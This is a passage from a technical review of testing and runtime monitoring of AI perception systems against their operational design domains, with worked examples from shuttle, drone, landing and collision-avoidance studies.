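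The second formula also limits the chance of rejecting a good detector. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000, and the team expects a true rate of one in 2,000. The team wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a detector that is as good as expected, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose true rate is at the limit. This takes about 31,500 tests, more than ten times the 2,995 needed for a run with no failures, so much of the testing serves to avoid rejecting good detectors.

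Other stopping rules are based on diminishing returns. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, allows a team to stop when no required category is empty, recent tests have added little new coverage and revealed few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty interval around the failure rate is narrow. This is sensible, but new failures may also stop appearing because the simulator can't produce the conditions that cause them, such as low sun.

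In practice, companies mix these approaches. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, mentioned coverage measures, requirements set before a test campaign, mileage targets for each stage of release, and comparisons with human driving. The study found no rule that everyone used, and engineering judgement was part of the decision.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

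Most representative tests reveal little about how a system fails. Suppose 1% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians happen at a junction in rain at dusk, and its detector misses 2% of pedestrians there and 0.01% everywhere else. Its overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.03%, and two-thirds of the misses come from that 1% of encounters.

With 10,000 tests, the manufacturer could follow the real frequencies or split the tests evenly:

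| | Representative | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Tests at wet junctions at dusk | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures in ordinary tests | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected failures at wet junctions at dusk | 2 | 100 |
| Raw failure rate | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Reweighted failure rate | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The representative set has a 13% chance of containing no failures at these junctions, so the team might never learn about its worst problem. The even split would give the team about 100 failures to study. But the even split's raw failure rate is more than 30 times too high, and a manager who saw only that number might cancel a good product.

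To resolve the conflict, the team weights the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in service, as in the cats and dogs example. Engineers use a similar method to speed up driving tests, sampling dangerous events more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate. Wiesbrock also proposes reweighting existing test results, including those from combinatorial tests, so his method is more compatible with pairwise testing than his criticism of it suggests.

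Too much oversampling makes the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. The even split gives the ordinary condition only half the tests, although that condition makes up 99% of service. For these failure rates, the estimate is most precise when about 12% of the tests are at the dangerous junctions. A team that mainly wants to find and fix failures would run more tests there.

Reweighting requires at least some tests in each condition that occurs in service, because no weight can make up for a missing result. The weights also have to be right. If wet junctions at dusk made up 3% of encounters instead of 1%, the overall failure rate would be about 0.07%. The team could recalculate this without running another test, and a second town with wetter evenings could do the same with its own weather records, which is a strong reason to publish results for each condition separately. If failures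 in some conditions are likely to cause worse injuries, the team can include severity in the weights too, but the result then measures risk rather than the failure rate.

### Coverage of a collision-avoidance system

In its aviation guidance, EASA asks for test data that are complete and representative, but does not specify how to measure either. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure representativeness and try it on two experimental systems that use neural networks to keep aircraft apart. VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HCAS advises them to turn. The inputs are numbers such as relative altitude and time to closest approach, so the ODD is a short list of ranges.

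For each input, the engineers choose a target distribution. It should come from real operations if possible, then from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. They divide the range into bins and compare the target share *P* in each bin with the share *Q* in the data, using two measures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) over the bins, and it becomes large when the data lack something the target contains. Cramér's V is the square root of the sum of (*Q* − *P*)²/*P*. Both are zero when *P* and *Q* match in every bin. The researchers suggest treating a divergence of 0.5 or more, or a V of 0.4 or more, as a fail, and stress that these are not regulatory limits.

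In the earlier fog example, if 30% of pedestrian encounters in the town are in fog but only 5% of the test set is, the divergence is 0.32 ("poor") and V is 0.55 (a fail).

The researchers also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, which EASA's guidance mentions. The test rejected even an input that matched its target distribution almost perfectly. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's 1.97 million rows, because the test picks up tiny deviations when there are so many samples. Correlation probably made the problem worse, since the test requires independent samples and the rows come from simulated flights, whose successive moments are far from independent.

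These are the results for all eight inputs that they assessed:

| System and input | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VCAS, own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VCAS, time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS, distance | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| HCAS, bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
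| HCAS, relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| HCAS, other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| HCAS, time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

An input passes only if every bin contains data and both measures are within tolerance, so four of the eight pass. Relative altitude is the most instructive failure. The data fill nearly 90% of the bins, but most of the samples are within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The problem may lie more with the target than with the data. The researchers assumed the target for the demonstration and acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster near the same altitude.

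Altitude fails on divergence but gets a "good" for V. Stefani and colleagues attribute this difference to the empty bins, which inflate the divergence. A simpler reason may be that they didn't calculate V by their stated formula. The formula divides chi-squared only by the number of samples, but their discussion also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom. With 100 bins, the extra division makes V about ten times smaller, and the published values look small enough for this to have happened. By the formula as written, altitude would score about 1.7 and fail clearly, and distance would drop from "excellent" to "moderate".

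This method checks one input at a time, so it can't find missing combinations. To find them, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs of VCAS into bins and counts all 55,296,000 combinations. It reduces this to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. Removing combinations in which a conflict can't happen in the time left, and those in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, leaves 76,416. The existing simulations covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. They weren't designed for coverage, and the useful result is the list of missing combinations.

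The researchers say the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but its last step removes some of them. Suppose an aircraft is 50 feet below another and descending at 100 feet per minute, with 20 seconds until they pass. The method excludes this case because the vertical gap is growing. Yet the aircraft will pass about 83 feet apart, within the study's 100-foot threshold for a near collision, and the system still has time to advise a faster descent.

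A combination counts as covered once a single data point falls inside it, and Stefani and colleagues are clear that this doesn't show the network gave good advice there. They assess representativeness before completeness, and filling the gaps could also undo that first check, because adding a scenario for each of the 74,415 missing combinations would change how often every condition appears in the data. The engineers could avoid this by keeping the added scenarios in a separate set, or by weighting them according to how often such encounters occur.

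## Finding gaps before deployment

If an ODD omits ambulances, a test set can cover every combination of conditions in the ODD and still contain no ambulances. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that coverage is measured against the ODD, whereas a vehicle has to deal safely with whatever it meets in deployment. To find conditions that the ODD missed, engineers have to start from another source, such as the site, the harm the system could cause, the trained model or recordings of real operation.

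### Comparing the ODD with the site

In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) asks for a comparison of the ODD with stakeholders' requirements before deployment. The town can do most of this itself. Its staff take the improved shuttle's definition and go through it attribute by attribute. For each one they drive the route or ask whoever holds the records, such as the weather service, the mobile network or the highways department. They might find the following (all the survey results are invented):

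| Attribute | Shuttle's ODD | Town's survey | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 25 mph or less | 30 mph for 400 metres near the station | Lower the limit on that stretch |
| Junctions | All except large roundabouts | One large roundabout on the ring road | Take a longer route through back streets |
| Light | Above 2,000 lux | Darker for 400 service hours a year | Test the cameras in lower light, then extend the ODD |
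| Fog | Excluded | 150 service hours a year, mostly before ten | Keep a driver on board on autumn mornings |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h | Heavier for 80 service hours a year | Send taxis instead |
| Mobile signal | 4G or 5G | None for 90 metres under the railway bridge | Install a transmitter |
| Traffic | Cars, buses, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians, parked vehicles | About 30 ambulances a day | Collect data, retrain and test with ambulances |
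| Local rules | Not mentioned | The market closes the High Street on Thursdays | Map and test a Thursday route |

The manufacturer can redesign the shuttle, the town can restrict the service, or the two can agree on a fallback such as an onboard driver. Sometimes changing the site is cheaper, as with the speed limit and the railway bridge.

Ambulances are easy to miss because someone who checked only the six listed kinds of traffic would find them all on the route. The definition is restrictive, so ambulances, which it does not list, are outside the ODD. The comparison therefore has to check each line of the ODD against the site, and also whether the ODD covers everything on the site.

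The town can also use the survey to work out how much service it is buying. The timetable runs from seven to six on 250 weekdays, which is 2,750 hours a year. Low light rules out 400 of those hours, fog 150 and rain 80, for a total of 630. But if 50 of the foggy hours and 20 of the rainy ones are also too dark, the town loses only 560 hours, or about 20% of the timetable. If 90 of the dark hours fall in December, when the timetable has about 230 hours, the town loses well over a third of that month's service.

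This method finds conditions that the town needs and the ODD excludes, but only if somebody has written both down. Low sun is in neither document, so the comparison misses it. ISO accepts that every practical ODD will have such omissions, so it asks for an objective boundary between the ODD and the target domain, and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

### The Treasure Island shuttle

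*The Loop Final Evaluation Report* (2024) from the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency describes how planners narrowed the planned area of a shuttle service in San Francisco. They first considered serving hilly Yerba Buena Island as well as Treasure Island, partly to try the shuttles on a range of slopes, but concluded that the ODD of existing shuttles limited the service to Treasure Island.

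NHTSA then reviewed the route. The shuttles drove at no more than 12 mph, and the only road between the housing and the ferry terminal had narrow lanes and nowhere to pull over to let traffic pass, so the agency dropped the ferry stop. At junctions with stop signs, it relied on an onboard attendant to take the shuttle through.

Each of these responses was sensible, but the service had originally been meant, in part, to connect to the ferry. Restricting a system can keep it inside its ODD while removing much of the reason for having it. The agency had also chosen its supplier before NHTSA's review. A buyer that surveys its route first can include the difficult road in its tender.

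Finally, the site kept changing because builders were replacing the island's streets throughout the trial. In December 2023 the road layout changed so much that the shuttles needed a new map. The agency decided that remapping would take too long and cost too much, and the service, planned for nine months, ended after four. Surveyors should therefore include planned road works in the site survey and repeat it when the works begin.

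Trials elsewhere suggest other problems to look for. *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* (Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons why a human took over from a shuttle on a 2.2-mile campus route, including vegetation in the shuttle's path, blocked stops, and loss of the satellite or mobile signal. Because vegetation grows with the seasons, a survey in March would miss a hedge that reaches the road by July.

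### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken, starts from possible harm instead of a list of conditions. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor.

ISO 21448 traces hazards to a functional insufficiency, either a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency and sets off a hazardous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

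*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which a car's radar has a field of view too narrow for bends. The weakness does no harm until the car approaches a slower vehicle on a bend and detects it late. Neither a test on a straight road nor one on an empty bend would reveal the problem.

The two kinds of insufficiency need different remedies. If a sign is missing from the specification, the engineers have to add it before anyone can test for it. If the radar can't detect objects around a bend, the specification may be fine and the car needs a better sensor, a lower speed or a smaller ODD. ISO also counts foreseeable misuse as a potential triggering condition. For example, a driver might switch on the system outside the ODD given in the manual.

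ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. The examples below can include unknown scenarios only because the shuttle is invented, since real developers couldn't name a scenario they didn't know about.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian steps out from behind the bus shelter | The shuttle follows a bus on a dry road |
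| Unknown | The hospital's glass doors reflect a pedestrian, and the software merges the person with the reflection | A brass band crosses the road, and the shuttle waits |

Developers take known hazardous scenarios one at a time and decide whether the system's response to the triggering condition is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system, restrict its use or hand control to a person, and then test again. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with long drives and large simulations. As Borg and colleagues explain, each one that developers discover becomes a known scenario. A growing list of known hazards can therefore be a sign of progress, provided that developers then fix them.

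Developers can't find every unknown scenario, so they also need statistical evidence that the remaining ones are rare. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes explicit evaluation for known scenarios and statistical testing for unknown ones. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but has no measure of how many hazardous scenarios remain or how often they occur. A long run without failures can put an upper bound on the overall rate of harm on similar roads, but it can't identify the scenarios that would cause harm.

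The statistics also have to account for conditions that occur together, such as fog and early journeys. If the afternoon clinics close as the sun gets low, patients will cross in low sun far more often than if the two were independent.

### Where to look for triggering conditions

Engineers usually begin with a checklist, such as the five groups of triggering conditions in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023): the environment, the infrastructure, interference with communications, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), they usually define the ODD, identify conditions that could impair the system, and build test scenarios around those conditions. An engineer who looks for these conditions only within the ODD's attributes will probably miss whatever the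 ODD left out.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how software can extend the search for gaps. AI generates layouts for a simulator, with conditions such as clutter, narrow passages or objects that block the view. If a layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, the system flags it as an unknown hazardous scenario. This can find dangerous arrangements that no engineer would have tried. But the system builds its scenarios from a fixed vocabulary of spatial layouts, so it is unlikely to reveal that the hospital's doors are reflective.

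Starting from observed errors is more promising for that kind of problem. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) begins with an expert-built statistical model of what impairs perception. When the data depart from that model more often than chance would explain, the method adds a triggering condition, on the assumption that one is missing. If the shuttle's detector made most of its errors beside the hospital in dry, bright weather, the rain and darkness in the experts' model couldn't explain them. Someone would still have to visit the site to identify the doors as the cause.

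Applying ISO 21448 can reveal gaps in the specification, as well as weaknesses under conditions that the developer claims to handle, whether or not anyone has tested them. The standard may change, since ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025.

### The domain a neural network responds to

All these methods describe conditions in words that people understand, such as "fog" and "reflection". Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that relying too heavily on such descriptions leads to missed hazards and false confidence.

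The argument starts from a comparison with conventional engineering. If a part has to work within a certain temperature range, engineers can build it for that range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator also understands the range roughly as the designers did. A neural network does not have this understanding. It receives arrays of numbers, and the set of arrays it responds to correctly may have little to do with categories like "urban road" or "light rain". On this view, adding detail to the ODD, edge cases to the tests and data to the training set will "at best" plug "a few more holes".

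In one of their examples, a widely used object detector labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. The other is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost track of her path.

Street art supports the argument better than the Tempe crash does, because few people would think of street art as a difficult condition. A person pushing a bicycle across the road, as in Tempe, is easy to describe, so a more thorough list of scenarios could have included it.

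Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers still design the model from a human-defined domain, but then examine it to find where it actually works. They would handle each gap between the two elsewhere in the system if possible. They would retrain the model only if the gap was dangerous and could not be handled any other way, partly because retraining can again change where the model works. They don't yet have a method for examining the model this way and say they are unsure how feasible it is.

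The best reply is that a written ODD serves purposes that a map of the network's behaviour can't. ISO wants users, insurers and regulators to learn from it what a vehicle can and can't do. The town can cancel a journey when fog is forecast, but no forecast covers patterns of numbers inside a network. Safety engineers would also have to translate the network's domain into human terms before they could act on it, which Ryan and McDermid recognise as a substantial challenge.

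The two domains are better used together than treated as alternatives. The criticism is strongest when it concerns evidence, because passing a test in each named condition doesn't show that the model works throughout those conditions. SMIRK, for instance, rejected a construction worker in clear daylight on an open road.

### Test data that aim for failures

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow an idea from ordinary software testing: a good test is one that is likely to reveal a defect. Their process has four steps:

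1. Choose a measure of the test data, such as how many pairs of conditions they cover, and identify the kind of defect it could reveal.
2. Apply the measure, and add images if the data fall short of the target.
3. Run the model on the new images. If its score drops, the images have probably exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with another measure that could reveal a different kind of defect.

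They tried it on a model that recognises stop signs and another that identifies railway tracks in images. The track model's score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, measured as for SMIRK's boxes and averaged over the classes.

| Model and measure | Original images | Change to the images | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs missed | 3.33% | Artificial snow | 32.6% |
| Stop signs missed | 3.33% | Synthetic images that produce new patterns of activity in the network | 98.33% |
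| Track overlap | 57.68% | Artificial fog | 43.87% |
| Track overlap | 57.89% | Random noise | About 5% |

In another test, which added small, deliberately misleading changes to images, the first model detected a stop sign where there was none in 25.82% of cases.

The railway result shows that a coverage score can be high even when the labels omit a relevant condition. Before adding fog, the researchers found that the test images contained 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.71%. The only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the lack of fog didn't lower the score.

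These results support both sides of the argument about human descriptions. Snow and fog are conditions people can describe in ordinary words, and adding them took little effort and exposed serious weaknesses. But the worst result for stop signs came from images chosen using the network's internal activity, which no list of weather conditions would have suggested.

It is harder to tell how much the images that caused 98% of the misses matter, because a camera may never record anything like them. Sahu and Carlan warn that engineers must check whether artificial changes could occur within the ODD. Artificial snow also only approximates real snow. The most useful next step after a bad score is to collect real images of the condition and test again.

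This process mainly finds conditions that the developer claims to handle but hasn't tested. For example, the stop-sign model's ODD included all weather, but its test images had no snow. The process can't estimate how often the model fails in service, because the developer selects images for their difficulty. Its results also depend on the chosen measures.

### Inferring the domain from recorded data

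Engineers can also derive the ODD from recordings instead of defining it first. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems whose conditions can be written as a list of numbers, such as altitude and speed. The method needs recorded states that belong in the ODD and can also use states known to be outside it. The engineers must supply the resolution of the recording equipment and decide what share of valid new states they are willing to exclude by mistake.

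The software sets aside some recordings for later and removes near-duplicates from the rest, so that an aircraft that spends an hour in one state doesn't distort the result. It then places a smooth bump, or kernel, over each remaining state *xᵢ*. The bump's height αᵢ(*x*) is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards zero with distance. The bumps combine into a single score, the affinity:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

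If only two bumps reach a point, with heights of 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state is inside the inferred ODD if its affinity is at or above a threshold, which the software sets using the recordings it put aside.

The width of each bump depends on the distance to its nearest neighbour. The bumps are wide enough to join up where recordings are dense, but an isolated recording gets a narrow one, so a single unusual flight adds little to the ODD. If a state known to be outside the ODD still scores too high, the software repeatedly shrinks whichever bump contributes most until the score is low enough.

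The kernel method follows irregular shapes much better than a convex hull, which is the tightest boundary without dents or holes that encloses the data. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the data of VCAS, the aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in that region, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%. When the software also received points from the region, labelled as outside, the kernel method's figure fell to 0.55%.

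The researchers then compared the inferred ODDs with the known ones for VCAS and its companion HCAS, using a million test states for each. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the known ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the valid states for VCAS and 46% for HCAS. The recordings did not cover large parts of either ODD. The researchers had allowed the method to exclude up to 10% of valid states, but that limit applies only to new states that resemble the recordings, so it would not hold if an airline opened a very different route.

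The greater danger is that the method treats whatever happened as acceptable. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred ODD will include any unsafe conditions in the recordings. Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer records six months of trials, including foggy mornings on which the shuttle nearly hit two pedestrians. Unless someone notices the near misses and labels those states as outside the ODD, the inferred ODD will include fog. The researchers therefore present the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, and leave the question of safety to methods such as those in ISO 21448.

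Limits based on measured failures avoid this problem. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests AI driving models with increasing sensor noise and finds a separate limit for each of six scenarios, because a single limit was too strict for four of them. It also considers how severe the failures are, since two disturbances can cause the same average error in the car's path but different numbers of serious failures. For the shuttle, this would mean measuring how much rain the detector tolerates at each kind of junction. That takes many tests in dangerous conditions, most of which would have to be run in a simulator.

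Inferring a domain from recordings may be more useful for describing the town than the shuttle. Including a condition in a target domain doesn't imply that the shuttle can handle it. The town could fit instruments to its existing minibus for a year and compare the results with the manufacturer's ODD. The recordings would include the foggy mornings and any combinations of conditions that the survey missed. They would show low sun only if the instruments recorded the sun's angle as well as the amount of light.

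## Monitoring whether the system is still inside its domain

If the light begins to fade when the shuttle is halfway to the hospital, the town's survey can't help. Onboard software called a runtime monitor has to compare the conditions with the ODD continuously.

### Inputs, comparison and response

The shuttle's monitor reads a light meter, a rain sensor, the speedometer and the mobile modem, and uses satellite positioning to look up the road on a map. Together these readings describe the current operational domain. The monitor checks each one against the written definition, including conditional rules such as the 15 mph limit in rain. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a response.

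The mildest response is a warning to the control room, ideally before the shuttle reaches the limit. The next is a restriction, such as a lower speed. The last is a minimal risk condition, usually a controlled stop.

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles require the driving system to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light intensity and lane markings, and to anticipate exits from the ODD. When the vehicle reaches an ODD boundary, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 15 mph takes less than two seconds and about six metres. The vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

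A fault in the vehicle can also lead to restrictions. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* proposes changing the ODD while the vehicle is running to match what its systems can still do. If the shuttle's rain sensor broke, for instance, the shuttle could finish the day with an ODD that covers only dry weather, provided the control room watched the forecast.

A single threshold can make a monitor switch back and forth. On a cloudy day the light might cross 2,000 lux twenty times in an hour, and the shuttle would stop or start each time. Engineers can prevent most of this by setting a higher threshold for restarting, say 2,300 lux.

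### Three problems that need different monitors

People often mix up three problems: conditions outside the ODD, an input unlike the training data, and a model output that is likely to be wrong. Any one of them can occur without the other two:

| Situation | Outside the ODD | Unlike the training data | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mobile signal drops under the railway bridge, but the camera image is ordinary | Yes | No | No |
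| The council paints the High Street green, and the detector still finds every pedestrian | No | Yes | No |
| On an ordinary dry morning, the detector misses a woman beside a parked van | No | No | Yes |

The last case needn't involve anything unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain examples that the model gets wrong.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct. Any other input is "out-of-model-scope", and a perfect monitor would reject exactly those inputs. Nobody can build one for the shuttle, because it would need the right answer for every image. Practical monitors look for signs of error instead, such as low confidence or unusual activity inside the network.

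The term "out of model scope" already has a second meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of scope if the network's internal activity lacks the meaningful features that its predictions normally rely on. An input that the model got right by luck would therefore be out of scope under this definition, though in scope under the first. The second definition is arguably better for safety, since luck may not last, but two suppliers could offer "out-of-model-scope monitors" that detect different things.

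### The vision-based landing study

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) compares monitors for all three problems, using the runway-detection task and dataset described earlier.

The ODD has four parts. The runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and the weather is clear daylight. Six ranges define the cone:

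| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The researchers kept only the 7,868 of the 12,212 training images that were inside the cone. A monitor trained on the others too would have treated positions outside the ODD as normal. They then split these images by runway, with 22 runways for training and five for validation, so that near-identical pictures couldn't end up in both sets.

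They trained a small object detector and placed three monitors around it:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It doesn't check the weather or the light, because the dataset has no suitable records of them.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
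- The out-of-model-scope monitor uses values from inside the detector. During development, it groups the values that accompany correct detections and records the range of each group. In use, it rejects detections whose values fall outside all the groups.

The first two run before the detector and the third runs after it.

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely. The researchers measured safety gain (errors that the monitor rejects), residual hazard (errors that it accepts) and availability cost (correct results that it rejects), each as a share of all images. The last column below is calculated from the other three:

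| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
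| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject about half of the errors, which is why Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The system is therefore only slightly more reliable on the images that get through than it was without any monitor.

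The ODD monitor's result is the most surprising. The detector was right on about 78% of images outside the cone and 80% of images inside it, so crossing the boundary made little difference to its performance. The boundary still matters because the safety case covers only the cone, and an aircraft outside it may have other problems. The study evaluates every monitor by whether the detector was wrong, which is appropriate for the out-of-model-scope monitor but a harsh test for the ODD monitor.

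In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the same images in five ways at three strengths, without changing the recorded positions. The ODD monitor couldn't detect any of this, so they tested only the other two. Here are three of the fifteen results, again as shares of all images:

| Change to the images | Detector wrong | Errors caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Correct results it rejected | Errors caught by out-of-model-scope monitor |
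|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| Strongest fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% |

The out-of-model-scope monitor catches few errors here, even when the detector fails on four images in five, possibly because the noise disturbs the internal values the monitor depends on. The out-of-distribution monitor is much more useful, although it misses most of the errors from medium blur.

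The three problems are easy to confuse in the case of fog. The written ODD excludes fog, so a complete ODD monitor would reject every foggy image, including those in which the detector finds the runway. The study counts those rejections as a drawback, but if a visibility sensor triggered them, they would be enforcing the ODD.

The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. They also tested each image separately. During a real approach, the system could wait for the next image after a rejection, which would help if rejections were scattered but not if they came in long runs.

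### A drone flight test

Flight tests in Germany gave a more favourable result for ODD monitoring. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a six-rotor drone to represent an air taxi that must not land on people. They used a camera to check for people near the landing site, with mannequins in place of real people.

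The component's ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and a camera within 10° of vertical, inside a mapped area of the airfield. The researchers chose these limits from the training data and engineering judgement. The monitor calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain elevation on a map from the altitude given by satellite positioning. A "safety switch" marked a detection as trustworthy only if the flight conditions and the image both passed their checks.

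The team made 12 flights, some deliberately outside the ODD, and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled a random sample of 587 by hand. Across the whole sample, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. For images inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The benefit was probably larger than in the landing study because these flights went far beyond the limits, with one at 80 metres and two with the camera tilted by 45°. The results show that the detector works much better inside the ODD than well outside it, but not whether 50 metres is the right limit. The detector also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and no check of height or speed could catch those misses.

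For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The height, speed and camera angle were within limits, so only the image checks could reveal the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, so a monitor that checked only brightness would have missed that the camera was nearly useless. The edge measure was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so a simple threshold would detect the tape.

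In the test system, a warning light alerts the pilot when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the past 30 seconds. The pilot can still see the image and decides what to do. Torens and colleagues hadn't yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test an automatic response.

### Vision-language models as condition detectors

Some ODD attributes have no convenient sensor. A camera could show that the lane markings have worn away, but recognising this would normally require a model trained for the task, and each new condition would require another. Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, might instead recognise a condition from its written description.

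Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this in May 2026. They collected 2,320 pictures, ten for each of 232 conditions based partly on ISO's taxonomy. The pictures came from public sources and mostly showed daytime scenes in Europe and the United States. The researchers left out pedestrians and vehicles, for which specialised detectors already exist.

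GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. Given one long list of conditions, it picked the right one for 40% of the pictures. Splitting the list among five "experts", each with detailed step-by-step reasoning instructions, raised this to 73%. Accuracy was only 22% when the model first identified the road type and then chose from conditions that suit it. The paper attributes this drop to errors in the first step that carried over into the second.

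With the best instructions, the four models recognised these shares of the conditions (GPT-4o scored a point lower than before):

| Model | All | Markings | Scenery | Signs | Trigger conditions | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 72% | 75% | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 68% | 74% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 62% | 68% | 67% | 65% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 46% | 51% | 57% | 26% | 32% |

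"Trigger conditions" here means things that make driving harder, such as a sign that is difficult to read. The models had the most trouble with small or rare details, such as unusual markings and small areas of surface damage. The weather scores are based on only 120 pictures, so Llama's lead over GPT-4o is a difference of about six pictures.

Each picture had only one label, so the researchers couldn't use this dataset to measure how often the models reported conditions that weren't there. They measured this with Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs with broader categories and more complete labels. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, and 82% of its reports were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its reports were correct. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false report could make a vehicle stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

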